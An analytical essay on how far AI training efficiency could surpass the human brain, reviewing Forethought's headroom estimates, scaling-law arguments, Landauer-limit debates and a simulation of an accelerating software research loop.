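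Byrnes expects much more. He guesses that something like one gaming graphics card would be enough both to run and to train a system with human abilities. Such a card can do about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so if training took as long as a human upbringing, the total would be about 10²³ FLOP. That is one OOM below the usual estimate for a lifetime and well within Carlsmith's range. The LessWrong post puts the requirement at least three OOMs beyond the best consumer card, because the known methods for learning from little data use so much computation. Byrnes replies that he based his guess mainly on how much computation he thinks the brain does, and much less on how little data it needs.

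The central estimates for the brain suggest that it, too, makes up for learning from few words by using more computation on each. Dividing 10²⁴ FLOP by a billion tokens gives 10¹⁵ FLOP for each token of language a person encounters, though much of that goes to seeing, moving and everything else a brain does. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP on 10 trillion tokens uses 10¹³ FLOP per token, a hundredth as much. A learner that matched the brain in both data and computation would therefore need 10,000 times less text than such a model, but only 100 times less computation.

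## How much better than the brain a learner could be

The human brain evolved with slow cells, 20 watts of power and a few decades in which to learn. A learner without those restrictions might learn much more from the same amount of computation. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden give the most detailed estimate of the possible gain. They guess that the best possible software could be 4 to 10 orders of magnitude more efficient than a human lifetime of learning.

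They mean how much a system trained with the roughly 10²⁴ FLOP that a person uses could improve before reaching the limit. They think there could be much less room to reduce the computation needed to match human abilities, since nobody could train a system with those abilities on the computation GPT-4 uses to produce one token.

### Seven possible gains

Davidson and Houlden list seven ways in which a learner could improve on the brain, and give a range for each.

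| Source of gain | Gain | In OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Enough experience for the brain's size | 10–100,000× | 1–5 |
| More relevant experience | 3–10× | 0.5–1 |
| Better teaching material | 3–300× | 0.5–2.5 |
| No biological constraints | 3–100× | 0.5–2 |
| Best combination of human traits | 3–10× | 0.5–1 |
| Better learning rules | 3–30× | 0.5–1.5 |
| Better coordination | 3–10× | 0.5–1 |
| All seven multiplied | 7,300× to 90 trillion× | 4–14 |

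The first and largest gain depends on a calculation of how much data a network the size of the brain should have. The second comes from how people spend their time. A future AI researcher studies for at most eight hours a day, and a machine could study for 24, which gives the low figure of three. If the person also studies AI for only ten of their first 30 years, relevant study takes up a ninth of their time, which gives a factor of nine, close to the high figure.

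Even focused study uses imperfect material. A gifted teacher who prepares carefully can explain a subject much faster than an average one, and AI could also provide examples of work better than any person's. In Patel and Han's experiments, six years of improvements in training text made small language models 12 times more efficient to train, which gives some support for the lower part of this range.

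The brain's biological constraints mostly concern its wiring. Signals between distant parts of the brain travel slowly. A synapse changes in response to activity near it, whereas the usual training method for AI traces an error back through the whole network and adjusts every parameter. The brain also cannot reuse one set of synapses in different places, as a Transformer does when it applies the same parameters to every word it reads. However, Davidson and Houlden point out that AI chips have constraints of their own, such as slow access to memory, and that evolution could adapt the brain's hardware and learning method to each other, which a software-only feedback loop could not do.

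To account for differences between people, they imagine combining all the genetic variants that raise intelligence, which they think might add more than 100 IQ points. They estimate that doubling the computation in a human lifetime would add about 30 points, so 100 points would correspond to about ten times as much computation (2^(100/30)). This is a bold extrapolation, because IQ scores come from ranking people. A score of 200 would mean about one person in 80 billion, so no test could check how much computation it corresponds to.

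Evolution also leaves bad designs in place. One of the giraffe's nerves, for example, runs down its neck and back up, ending close to where it started. A better search than evolution might find much better learning rules, including ones too complicated to fit in the genome. Finally, people have to coordinate through language, while copies of an AI system could share their internal states directly. This would make teams more capable, which is not quite the same as making one system learn more efficiently.

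Davidson and Houlden cut the top of their range from 14 OOMs to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap. Some clearly do, since good teaching material leaves out what is irrelevant, and a learner without biological constraints could use better learning rules. If we count relevance as part of quality, and combine constraints, human traits and learning rules into one item with the widest of their three ranges, the product is 2.4 to 10.5 OOMs. This supports the lower maximum, but it also lowers the minimum, which Davidson and Houlden left at 4.

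The full 14 OOMs would also require every gain to be at the top of its range. If the gains are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere in its range of OOMs, about 90% of combined outcomes fall between 6.6 and 11.2 OOMs. That would be a reason to raise the minimum and lower the maximum. But the guesses may not be independent, since people who are too optimistic about one gain are probably too optimistic about the others.

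### Whether the brain has too little data

The argument for the largest gain starts from Hoffmann and colleagues' rule for dividing a computing budget between a model's size and its data. Under that rule, the best balance is about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. Davidson and Houlden count each of the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses as a parameter and each second of a 30-year life as a data point, for a total of about 10⁹ data points. By this count, the brain has one data point for every 100,000 parameters, two million times fewer than it would have under the rule.

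The scaling formula shows how much computation such an imbalance would waste. According to Hoffmann and colleagues' original fit, a Transformer with 10¹⁴ parameters and 10⁹ data points would have only 0.007 added to its loss by its limited size, but 1.12 by its shortage of data. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each data point, so this model would need 6 × 10²³ FLOP. A model with 350 million parameters and 8 billion data points would reach the same loss with about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is 34,000 times less, or 4.5 OOMs, which matches Tamay Besiroglu's calculation for Davidson and Houlden. The corrected fit gives 4.7 OOMs.

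Nearly all of this saving comes from shrinking the model by a factor of 280,000. The smaller model needs eight times as much data, so by this calculation the brain is far too large and learns from too little data.

The results are absurd if we apply them to a real brain. One H100 chip could do 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in about five hours, yet no model with 350 million parameters has anything like human abilities. Chinchilla used almost the same computation as the brain-sized Transformer, but with the recommended balance of parameters and data. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.92 and the brain-sized model a loss of 2.82. If the formula applied to brains, Chinchilla would have been much more capable than a person, and it was not. A brain evidently learns far more from each data point than a Transformer of the same size would.

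Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the best balance for the brain might be completely different. They still find it very plausible that the brain has too little data, because no animal can spend thousands of years learning. This weaker claim could be true even though the formula fails. How much a better balance would save depends on what counts as a data point and a parameter.

A second of human experience contains much more than one token. The table uses the original fit to compare a brain-sized Transformer with a well-balanced one that reaches the same loss.

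| One second of experience counts as | Data points in a lifetime | Saving from a better balance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 data point | 10⁹ | 4.5 OOMs |
| 1,000 data points | 10¹² | 2.1 OOMs |
| 100,000 data points | 10¹⁴ | 0.8 OOMs |

In the second row, even the well-balanced Transformer would need about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is more than the central estimate for a human lifetime, so a better balance would bring no gain over the brain.

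An argument in *Brain Efficiency*, by the AI researcher Jacob Cannell, supports the last row. Cannell estimates that a person takes in about 10 billion images, words or other impressions in a lifetime. An image compresses to about 100,000 bits, which makes 10¹⁵ bits in all. The brain's 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses store about 5 bits each, which is also 10¹⁵ bits, and Cannell doubts that the match is a coincidence. If the two amounts do match, the brain's size suits the amount of information it receives. But the match is less convincing because most of those bits come from sight, which general intelligence does not require.

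The number of parameters is uncertain too. Millidge, in *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022), counts 16 billion neurons in the cerebrum and 1,000 to 10,000 synapses for a typical neuron there. At the low end, the cerebrum has 1.6 × 10¹³ synapses, and the saving falls from 4.5 to 3.8 OOMs. But one synapse may be equivalent to many parameters. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cites an experiment by Beniaguev and colleagues, who needed an artificial network with hundreds of thousands of parameters to imitate one neuron. That is tens or hundreds of parameters per synapse, which would make the brain look even more oversized. However, only quantities that can be adjusted during learning count as parameters, and it is not clear that a neuron can adjust that many.

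The rule of 20 also applies to a narrower problem than the one that shaped the brain. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it only gives the lowest training loss for a fixed training budget. It also assumes that the model sees each piece of text only once, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), whereas people go over their memories repeatedly. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) describes a different aim of getting the lowest loss from a fixed collection of text, with no limit on the computation used to repeat and rewrite it. A large brain that keeps reworking a small amount of experience fits this second aim better.

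Evolution probably favored a large brain over a long education for good reason. *From generative AI to the brain* (2025) applies the scaling rule to brain size and suggests that if an ordinary brain takes 15 years to train, one twice as large would take 60. That seems too long, because a brain with twice as many synapses also does twice as much computation each second. It would need only twice the data, and so 30 years, but even 30 years would be a serious disadvantage for an animal that has to survive until it can reproduce. AI developers don't have this constraint, so they could give a brain-like learner more experience if that would help it.

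The 4.5 OOMs figure is also a distance towards the floor, because it compares two ways of reaching the same loss, while Davidson and Houlden want the distance to the ceiling. The same formula can give a rough estimate of that distance, since Chinchilla used the same amount of computation as the brain-sized Transformer, with nearly the best balance between model size and data. To match Chinchilla's loss, the brain-sized model would need 300 times as much data and computation, or about 9,500 years of experience. By this measure the gain is 2.5 OOMs, near the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range for this item.

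### Guesses, childhood and precedent

None of the other six gains has a comparable calculation behind it. Davidson asked people how learning could become more efficient than the brain's and how large each gain might be, and other people then reviewed the results. A critic asked why better learning rules should be worth at most a factor of 30, and not 300 or three million, when known physics barely limits the answer. Davidson agreed that this item, which stands for all other possible improvements, is "especially ungrounded", and that the true uncertainty is much wider than the paper's range. He later called an upper limit of 16 OOMs above the brain reasonable, although it seemed too high to him.

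Davidson maintains that the interviews are still evidence, because they could have revealed no large improvements but revealed several. That is a reason to believe the brain is not the best possible learner, but it gives little reason to prefer an estimate of 4 to 10 OOMs to one of 2 or 20.

Another critic argued that evolution has already optimised the first years of life, when infants build a basic understanding of the world, and that better schooling later would hardly reduce the total learning a person needs. A member of the Forethought team replied by asking whether the critic would accept that learning after the age of five or six could become orders of magnitude more efficient, and noted that the objection does not address the shortage of data.

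This objection matters more for the floor than for the ceiling. Suppose the first two of a person's 30 years of learning are already as efficient as possible. Even if all later learning took no computation, a system with human abilities would still need a fifteenth of the usual amount, so the floor could be at most 1.2 OOMs below the brain. The ceiling could still be much higher, because a developer with the full budget would spend only a fifteenth of it on the infant stage and use the rest far more efficiently than a person does. The infant stage is also unlikely to be perfect. Evolution could only find the best method for a biological brain, and a machine might learn the same things by a method that no brain could use.

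Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that gains of 4 to 10 OOMs would be much bigger than any seen so far in training efficiency. The largest in their data was 2 OOMs in three years, for GPT-2. A reader replied that this record measures progress towards the floor at a fixed level of ability, where they expect less room, and Davidson accepted that this weakens the objection. The reader also noted that the cost of transistors fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005. Davidson answered that transistors began far behind what evolution had achieved, whereas the 4 to 10 OOMs begin at the level of the brain. Neither precedent is similar enough to settle whether such gains are possible.

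### Landauer's limit

Some people doubt that anything could be much better than the brain, because they think it is already close to a physical limit that Rolf Landauer identified in 1961, the minimum energy needed to erase information. A bit can be in either of two states before a computer erases it, but in only one afterwards. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total number of possible states cannot fall, so the surroundings must make up the difference by absorbing heat. At room temperature, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

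Forethought uses this figure to estimate how efficient chips could become. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one erases at least 8 bits, or about 10 with some intermediate steps. One joule can therefore power at most 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. Today's chips perform about 10¹³ per joule, so they could become up to 6.5 OOMs more efficient. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts, it gets 5 × 10¹³ per joule, nearly 6 OOMs below the limit.

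Cannell argues that no ordinary computer could come near Landauer's minimum. At that energy a bit is almost as likely to be wrong as right, and making it reliable takes about 50 times as much energy. Cannell also thinks synapses multiply by letting charged particles flow through them, and that 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 particles. To estimate the energy needed to send signals, Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and assumes each tile uses the energy of one bit to pass a signal on. Moving a bit one millimetre then takes 10 to 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), which is about what real chips use.

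By Cannell's accounting, the brain's wiring alone needs up to a watt, and the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best possible energy efficiency for its size. It also could not be much smaller, because a brain a tenth as wide that used the same power would reach about 900°C without active cooling. If this is right, AI hardware that matches the brain will already have used up most of the possible improvement, and progress would slow from then on.

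*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply on the same forum, disputes each step. A computer can use plenty of energy to hold a bit reliably and then recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. A digital circuit could in principle multiply two 8-bit numbers with less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's synapse. Moving information requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

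Cannell answered that recovering the energy would take a reversible computer, which may never be practical at room temperature and which hardly anyone is trying to build. He agreed that he should say his claim is about conventional computers. This is a large concession, because the claim then rests on a judgement about engineering rather than on a law of physics.

Cannell also helped fund a prize for new technical arguments about his claims. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* describes the winning entries. Byrnes, one of the winners, rejected the model of a wire as a row of tiles because the voltage in a short wire rises along its whole length at once, so no tile has to copy a bit from its neighbour. Another winner calculated that a 100-metre coaxial cable, a thick shielded cable that carries radio signals, loses about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre as heat,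 some 200 times less than the minimum Cannell had proposed. The organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's view, became much more sceptical of it and concluded that the tile model was probably invalid.

The cable proves that Cannell's figure for wires is not a law of nature, but chips may not be able to do as well, because they have to fit billions of much thinner wires into a small space. Cannell could still be roughly right about the computers people build in the next few years.

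### Energy efficiency and learning efficiency

Even a brain at the limit of energy efficiency could have a poor learning algorithm. Landauer's limit applies to the energy each operation uses, not to the number of operations a task takes. On a chip with perfect energy efficiency, sorting a million items by comparing every pair would still take about 26,000 times as much energy as merge sort. Rewriting an AI system's code cannot change the energy efficiency of its chips, but it can greatly reduce the number of operations they perform. For this reason, Forethought estimates the limits of software and chips separately.

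Cannell argues separately that the brain's algorithms are good, but calls this case "softer and less quantitative" than his case about hardware. His best example is vision. People recognise what they see in a tenth of a second to a second, which leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred steps from one group of neurons to the next. Artificial networks trained on natural images also develop first layers much like the brain's. He further argues that the brain and artificial networks follow the same kind of power law as they learn, and that no practical learner could follow a fundamentally better one. He therefore expects some room for better software, but not much.

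The power law is weak evidence for that conclusion, because two learners can follow the same law with very different constants, and better constants alone can save a lot of computation. The argument from vision is stronger, but it applies only to vision, which evolution has been improving for hundreds of millions of years.

Cannell accepts that the brain is probably inefficient at tasks that are new in evolutionary terms, such as multiplying large numbers. A chip can multiply two four-digit numbers in one operation. If a person takes a minute to do it, their brain performs about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations in that time, although much of that work is unrelated to the multiplication. AI research is at least as new as arithmetic, so evolution has had no time to adapt the brain to it either.

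## Published estimates of the total headroom

The total headroom is the efficiency gap between AI systems and the brain plus the gap between the brain and the best possible software. Researchers at Forethought added the two in several 2025 publications and got central estimates of 11 to 14 OOMs. A total of 11 OOMs would mean that today's software needs 100 billion times as much computation as the best possible software to reach the same result.

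A March 2025 Forethought estimate starts from a future model trained with 10²⁹ FLOP, 5 OOMs more than the usual estimate for a human lifetime. Davidson and Houlden expect another 4 to 10 OOMs beyond the brain, for a total of 9 to 15 and a midpoint of 12. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) also arrives at 12, with 5 OOMs to reach the brain and 7 beyond it. Its summary gives 13 instead. That is probably a mistake, because the summary also equates the gain with about four jumps like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and the paper counts each jump as 3 OOMs.

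Davidson and Houlden start from the first system that fully automates AI research. They assume that training it takes 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 4 OOMs more than a person uses, but they use a range of 2 to 6 OOMs for this gap because both figures are uncertain. They estimate the total headroom at 6 to 16 OOMs, with a midpoint of 11. When they start from 2025 AI instead, they add 3 OOMs for the progress they expect before full automation.

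MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give no estimate of the total headroom. They estimate that language models learn about 100,000 times less efficiently than people, and they think the best algorithms would probably be far more than ten times as efficient as the brain. Multiplying the two gives well over 6 OOMs.

Two other figures are much lower. Davidson guessed in 2023 that if software progress began to accelerate by itself, the acceleration would last for 2 to 3 OOMs. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett (2025) doubt that it would last for even one OOM. Both figures are for the acceleration alone, which can cover a small part of the distance to the ceiling.

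| Source | Date | Starting point | Quantity measured | Method | Result in OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 2023 | Human-level AI | Software gain while progress accelerates | Personal judgement | 2–3 |
| Forethought | March 2025 | Model trained with 10²⁹ FLOP | Training efficiency | 5 to the brain, 4–10 beyond | 9–15, midpoint 12 |
| Davidson and colleagues | March 2025 | AI at the level of top humans, 10²⁹ FLOP | Training efficiency | 5 to the brain, about 7 beyond | 12 (13 in the summary) |
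| MacAskill and Moorhouse | 2025 | Model trained with 10²⁹ FLOP | Training efficiency | 5 to the brain, far more than 1 beyond | Well over 6 |
| Erdil and Barnett | 2025 | Automated AI research | Software gain before the loop fizzles out | Comparison with manufacturing | Under 1 |
| Davidson and Houlden | August 2025 | Full automation, 10²⁸ FLOP | Training efficiency | 2–6 to the brain, 4–10 beyond | 6–16, midpoint 11 |
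| Davidson and Houlden, variant | August 2025 | AI of 2025 | Training efficiency | Adds 3 to the row above | 9–19, midpoint 14 |

### The same estimate from different starting points

The totals for training efficiency differ mainly because they start from different systems. Each total is the gap between the compute used in a training run and the 10²⁴ FLOP of a human lifetime, plus the gains beyond the brain. With those gains fixed at 4 to 10 OOMs, the total depends only on the size of the training run.

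| Computation used to train the starting system | OOMs to reach the brain | Total | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 6–12 | 9 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 3 | 7–13 | 10 |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 4 | 8–14 | 11 |
| 10²⁹ FLOP | 5 | 9–15 | 12 |

Forethought's March estimate, Davidson and colleagues' estimate of 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs), and the midpoint of Davidson and Houlden's range all come to 11 OOMs when measured from a common starting point of 10²⁸ FLOP. The variant that starts in 2025 is the same estimate plus three OOMs of expected progress.

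These publications share authors and sources, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill also wrote Forethought's March note, which takes its figure for the gains beyond the brain from Davidson and Houlden. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the note. The publications amount to a single estimate, and an error in the guesses about the brain would affect all of them. An OpenAI employee gave a more independent opinion in an online discussion of Davidson's earlier work. The employee thought that a system as good as an OpenAI researcher would still have "several OOMs at least" (orders of magnitude) of easily found improvements ahead of it, which is compatible with almost any of the totals.

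Davidson and Houlden chose 10²⁸ FLOP partly for convenience. They call their calculation "very toy", and the figure is a tenth of what Epoch AI thought the largest developer could use by 2030. It also fits their definition of full automation. A company whose chips do 10²¹ FLOP per second could finish a training run of that size in about four months. If the resulting system does as much research per FLOP as a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the same chips could then run the equivalent of a million researchers. For a company with 1,000 human researchers, that is roughly 30 AI researchers per person, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human.

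The comparison depends on how much research the system is assumed to do per FLOP. If the system needed ten times as much computation as a brain to do the same work, the company could run only 100,000 researchers and would need better software or more chips to meet the definition. By then the headroom might be smaller.

Starting from an earlier date makes the total much larger. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) measures progress in "2020-FLOP", the computation that the algorithms of 2020 would have needed for the same result. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Davidson's summary of that work, gives a median of 10³⁶ FLOP for training human-level AI with 2020 algorithms. That is 12 OOMs more than a human lifetime, so adding the later guess of 4 to 10 would put the ceiling 16 to 22 OOMs above the software of 2020. Davidson also considers a requirement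 of 10³¹ FLOP, which would lower the range to 11 to 17 OOMs. Most of the difference between a forecast of 22 OOMs and one of 11 is progress that one of them assumes will already have happened, rather than disagreement about the ceiling.

Choosing a common starting point does not reduce the uncertainty about the brain's computation or about the gains beyond the brain.

### What one order of magnitude buys

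All these totals measure training efficiency, which does not translate directly into how much research an AI system can do. Suppose new methods make training twice as efficient, and a developer uses them to train a better model with the same computation. Davidson and Houlden ask how many times the developer would have to double the number of copies of the old model to get an equally useful workforce. Small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7 doublings, studies of human productivity suggest 2.5, and Davidson and Houlden settle on 2.

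The gain is smaller if the developer wants copies of the same model that take less compute to run. They read the rule for sizing training runs to mean that making training four times as efficient makes running a model two to four times as efficient. The table applies these conversion rates, and some for time, to a total of 11 orders of magnitude.

| Unit | Exchange rate | Equivalent of 11 OOMs of training efficiency |
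|---|---|---|
| Number of equally useful copies | 1.7–2.5 OOMs per OOM | 19–28 OOMs |
| Efficiency of running a model of fixed ability | 0.5–1 OOM per OOM | 5.5–11 OOMs |
| Jumps like GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 3 OOMs each | 3.7 jumps |
| Years of AI progress from software and hardware together | 1 OOM a year | 11 years |
| Years of progress from software alone | 0.5 OOM a year | 22 years |

The first two rows extrapolate local exchange rates across 11 OOMs, so they show how much the choice of unit matters and are not forecasts. Running a model of fixed ability takes some minimum amount of compute, which may rule out savings anywhere near 5.5 OOMs. Nobody knows whether each doubling of training efficiency would still be worth two doublings in the number of copies for a model far beyond human ability.

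The last two rows show why Davidson and Houlden can describe their range as "6-16 years worth of AI progress". Davidson and Houlden assume that effective compute has grown tenfold a year and that software contributed half of this growth, measured in orders of magnitude, so a year of overall progress equals two years of software progress. Anson Ho's more recent best guess for software alone is tenfold a year, which would reduce the figure in the last row to 11 years with the same ceiling.

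Davidson and Houlden also quote an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that a million-fold increase in effective compute might provide 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. In their example, 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts would become 30 million, each better than a top human expert by about three times the gap between a top expert and a median one. This example uses 6 of the 11 OOMs and depends on capabilities continuing to rise with effective compute as they have so far.

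Another problem with the totals is that they combine two different measures. The gap between AI and the brain measures how much less compute could produce the same ability. A person learns to do research with 10²⁴ FLOP, while the AI system needs 10²⁸. The gains beyond the brain are improvements with a fixed amount of compute, as Davidson and Houlden specify. We can add the two only if each improvement reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale.

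Some improvements save more computation at larger budgets, as the switch from LSTMs to Transformers did. If the brain's way of learning has a similar advantage over today's methods, the gap of 4 OOMs would be wider at the larger budgets that matter for the ceiling, and the published totals would be too low. But the brain evolved to learn from the little data available in a short life. If the brain's methods are especially good only under those conditions, their advantage would shrink at larger budgets, and the totals would be too high.

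The totals also leave out gains that do not come from training, such as better prompts and tools. Forethought expects these to raise the total somewhat. But it also leaves out regulation and other human constraints, which could stop progress long before software reached its limit.

### How long progress accelerates

Acceleration could be brief even if the ceiling is distant, because r can fall below 1 when most of the headroom is still left. If r starts at 1.2, Davidson and Houlden's median, and falls steadily to zero over 11 OOMs, it reaches 1 after only 1.8 OOMs. Software could then improve by another 9.2 OOMs, but each doubling would take longer than the one before.

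Davidson's 2023 guess of 2 to 3 OOMs fits the later totals well. It applies only if software progress accelerates on its own, which he thought was about 65% likely. Alongside their figure of 12 OOMs, Davidson and colleagues describe a similar scenario, in which a rapid software loop slows after about 3 OOMs and AI progress picks up again later through better and more plentiful chips. They also describe a faster scenario, in which the loop continues for 6 OOMs or more, and find both fairly plausible.

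Erdil and Barnett expect acceleration to end early for a different reason. AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need computing power, which would stay fixed in a software-only loop. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. They know of no good estimate for AI research, so they use the 0.7 that Oberfield and Raval found for labour and capital in US manufacturing. They say that with this elasticity, the loop would fizzle out before efficiency had improved by one order of magnitude.

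A standard formula for combining two inputs shows why. Suppose research labour and computing power start out equally important. With an elasticity of 0.7, ten times as much labour and the same computing power would make research 2.4 times as fast, and even unlimited labour would make it only five times as fast. With an elasticity of 1, which Davidson and Houlden assume, ten times the labour would make research 3.2 times as fast, and there would be no maximum speed.

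This argument would work equally well if the ceiling were 100 OOMs away, because the limit it describes comes from a shortage of experiments, which a company could ease by buying more chips. Erdil and Barnett also concede that their evidence is poor and that AI research might be unusual. Their disagreement with Davidson and Houlden, who expect the loop to last at least several OOMs, is about the research process and not about how good software could eventually become.

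To connect the two questions, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest assuming that a loop is equally likely to stop at any point between its start and the ceiling, so that on average it covers half the distance in OOMs. The 5 OOMs between AI and the brain would then give an expected gain of 2.5, and a ceiling 12 OOMs away would give 6. In their rapid scenario, they assume that a software loop adds 6 OOMs within a decade, on top of 3 from ordinary progress. Equal chances are a way of expressing ignorance, though, and someone who expects a shortage of experiments should put much more weight on an early stop.

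### How well founded the totals are

Forethought describes its limits for both software and chips as physical. The limit for chips uses Landauer's minimum energy, but the estimate of 12 orders of magnitude for software isn't based on any law of physics.

On the forum where Davidson discussed the August paper, one critic said they had read it twice without finding an argument that justified 4 to 10 OOMs beyond the brain. They worried that readers would take its 40 pages of equations and simulations as a sign that the forecast was well supported. Another reader argued that the result depends almost entirely on the distance to the ceiling, and could be anything from slightly better programming tools to an AI of practically unlimited power, so any estimate of that distance risks assuming the answer.

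Davidson replied that the model takes only four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it approaches each input from several angles. He accepted that a wider range for the ceiling would put more probability on very dramatic outcomes. He removed the word "exactly" from a description of what the paper forecasts, and added warnings that the estimate involves guesswork and that some gains could exceed its upper figures.

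He argued that the paper did contain some evidence about how far a loop could go. He pointed to the chance that r is already below 1, and to how large 10 orders of magnitude is compared with past gains in machine learning. He also cited the estimated gap between AI and the brain, the rough calculations behind some of the gains beyond that gap, and his interviews.

The first two points are good reasons to doubt that a loop would go very far, but they are not evidence about the ceiling. A loop can stall far below the ceiling, and a field's past gains show only how far it has come. The gap between AI and the brain is better evidence because it compares a training run with a learner that exists. But that gap could disappear if the brain does much more computation than the central estimate. The estimates of gains beyond the brain are weaker still, since the largest applies a formula for Transformers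 to the brain, which clearly does not follow it.

Davidson also argued that his paper contains at least as much evidence as earlier work on the speed of an intelligence explosion, including Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. That may be true, but it is a low standard for justifying a specific number. His better defence is that explicit guesses let other people replace the ones they disagree with and see how the forecast changes.

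Davidson and Houlden's published range may be too narrow, even though it gives the extremes more weight than its parts would justify. They treat every total from 6 to 16 OOMs as equally likely, which puts a 20% chance on a total below 8. That chance would be about 8% if the gap to the brain and the gains beyond it were independent, and each were equally likely to fall anywhere in its range. But they give no chance to a total of 5 or 17, and the evidence cannot rule out either.

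A range that accounted for the criticism would be much wider. Davidson has called an upper limit of 16 OOMs beyond the brain reasonable, and a lower limit of 2 is hard to rule out. If the gap between AI and the brain is 0 to 6 OOMs, the total headroom is 2 to 22 OOMs. Davidson thought someone could substantially improve his estimate of the ceiling by spending a week on research and expert interviews.

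## A simulation in which returns fall steadily to zero

An estimate of the ceiling shows how far software could improve, but not how quickly. In their 2025 paper for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden simulated the approach to the ceiling. They started with Eth and Davidson's toy model, in which r stays constant, and changed it so that r falls in a straight line to zero at the ceiling.

The simulation starts at full automation and keeps hardware fixed. It also assumes that nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe or legal.

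### The equations

The model has three equations:

Increase in S per unit of time = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = (bL)^α × (cC)^(1−α)

L = dS

S is the level of software, measured so that doubling it is worth as much as running twice as many copies of the same AI. R is research effort, which combines research labour (L) with the computing power available for experiments (C). In the third equation, better software supplies proportionally more labour, which feeds back into research effort. The letters a, b, c and d only set the units.

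The three exponents determine how the loop behaves:

- λ allows for duplicated work. At the central value of 0.6, twice the research effort produces progress 1.5 times as fast.
- α is the importance of labour compared with experiments. The central value is 0.5, which makes them equally important.
- β measures how much harder improvements become to find. At the central value of 0.25, each doubling of software cuts the growth rate by 16% if research effort stays the same.

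Suppose software has just doubled. The labour supply doubles too, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λα), or 1.23. Improvements also become harder to find, which multiplies it by 0.84. Together, these effects raise the growth rate by 3.5%, so the next doubling takes 3.4% less time.

Davidson and Houlden combine the exponents into two numbers, p = λα and r = λα/β. The number p is how many times the pace of progress doubles when a company doubles its parallel researchers. Their central values are p = 0.3 and r = 1.2. Each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. If p is 1, this is the rule in Eth and Davidson's toy model, and a smaller p makes the pace change more gradually.

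To keep software from becoming infinitely good in a finite time, Davidson and Houlden subtract a fixed amount from r after every doubling. The amount is the starting value of r divided by the number of doublings between the first software and the ceiling, so r has fallen by half after half of those doublings. Because p stays fixed, this is equivalent to raising β. In the central case, β rises from 0.25 to 0.5 by that halfway point.

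### The central case

The central distance to the ceiling is 11 OOMs, or 11 years of AI progress at the recent pace. Davidson and Houlden count each year as four doublings, which makes 44. (Eleven OOMs are strictly 36.5 doublings, so the rule rounds up generously.)

The simulation assumes that software has recently doubled every three months and that full automation immediately makes progress eight times as fast. The first doubling therefore takes 11.4 days. After each doubling, r falls by 0.027.

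Since r falls in a straight line, it reaches 1 after a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the distance, where r₀ is its starting value. If r starts at 1.2, that is one sixth of the distance, or about seven doublings. Progress accelerates until then, for less than three months. At its fastest, a doubling takes 9.8 days, and the pace is only about a sixth higher than at the start.

The table shows how long the next doubling takes at several points on the way to the ceiling, for three starting values of r. The figures come from the published equations, with p = 0.3 and 44 doublings, but Davidson and Houlden did not publish the figures themselves.

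| | r starts at 1.2 | r starts at 1.7 | r starts at 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the distance with accelerating progress | 17% | 41% | 72% |
| Change in doubling time after the first doubling | −3.4% | −8.2% | −13.9% |
| Doubling time at the start | 11.4 days | 11.4 days | 11.4 days |
| A quarter of the way | 10 days | 5.3 days | 2.4 days |
| Halfway | 21 days | 4.6 days | 16 hours |
| Three quarters of the way | 1 year | 17 days | 9 hours |
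| Last doubling | 600,000 years | 310 years | 8 days |
| Doublings in the first year | 26 | 37 | All 44, in 3.4 months |

In the central case, software would not reach the ceiling on any timescale that matters. It would cover three quarters of the distance in about three years, and the remaining doublings would take longer and longer. Nearly all the speed would come from the initial jump when AI takes over the research. The feedback loop would slightly reduce total progress over the first year, because software would double 26 times, compared with 32 if the pace stayed at eight times the old one.

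With a higher starting r of 3.6, the pace increases about thirtyfold and software reaches the ceiling within months. Progress still slows, but only in the last few doublings. Some doublings take nine hours, far less than any training run for a leading AI model, because the basic model doesn't account for training time.

### Where the inputs come from

The initial speed-up matters a great deal in the central case, and the evidence for it is mostly guesses. Five AI researchers estimated the effect of replacing each person with 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast, and their answers imply that software would progress about 10 times as fast. When the interviewer asked about separate sources of improvement, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the implied total rose to 28 times. A different survey asked researchers how much less they could do with a tenth of the computing power, which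 led to an estimate of 21 times.

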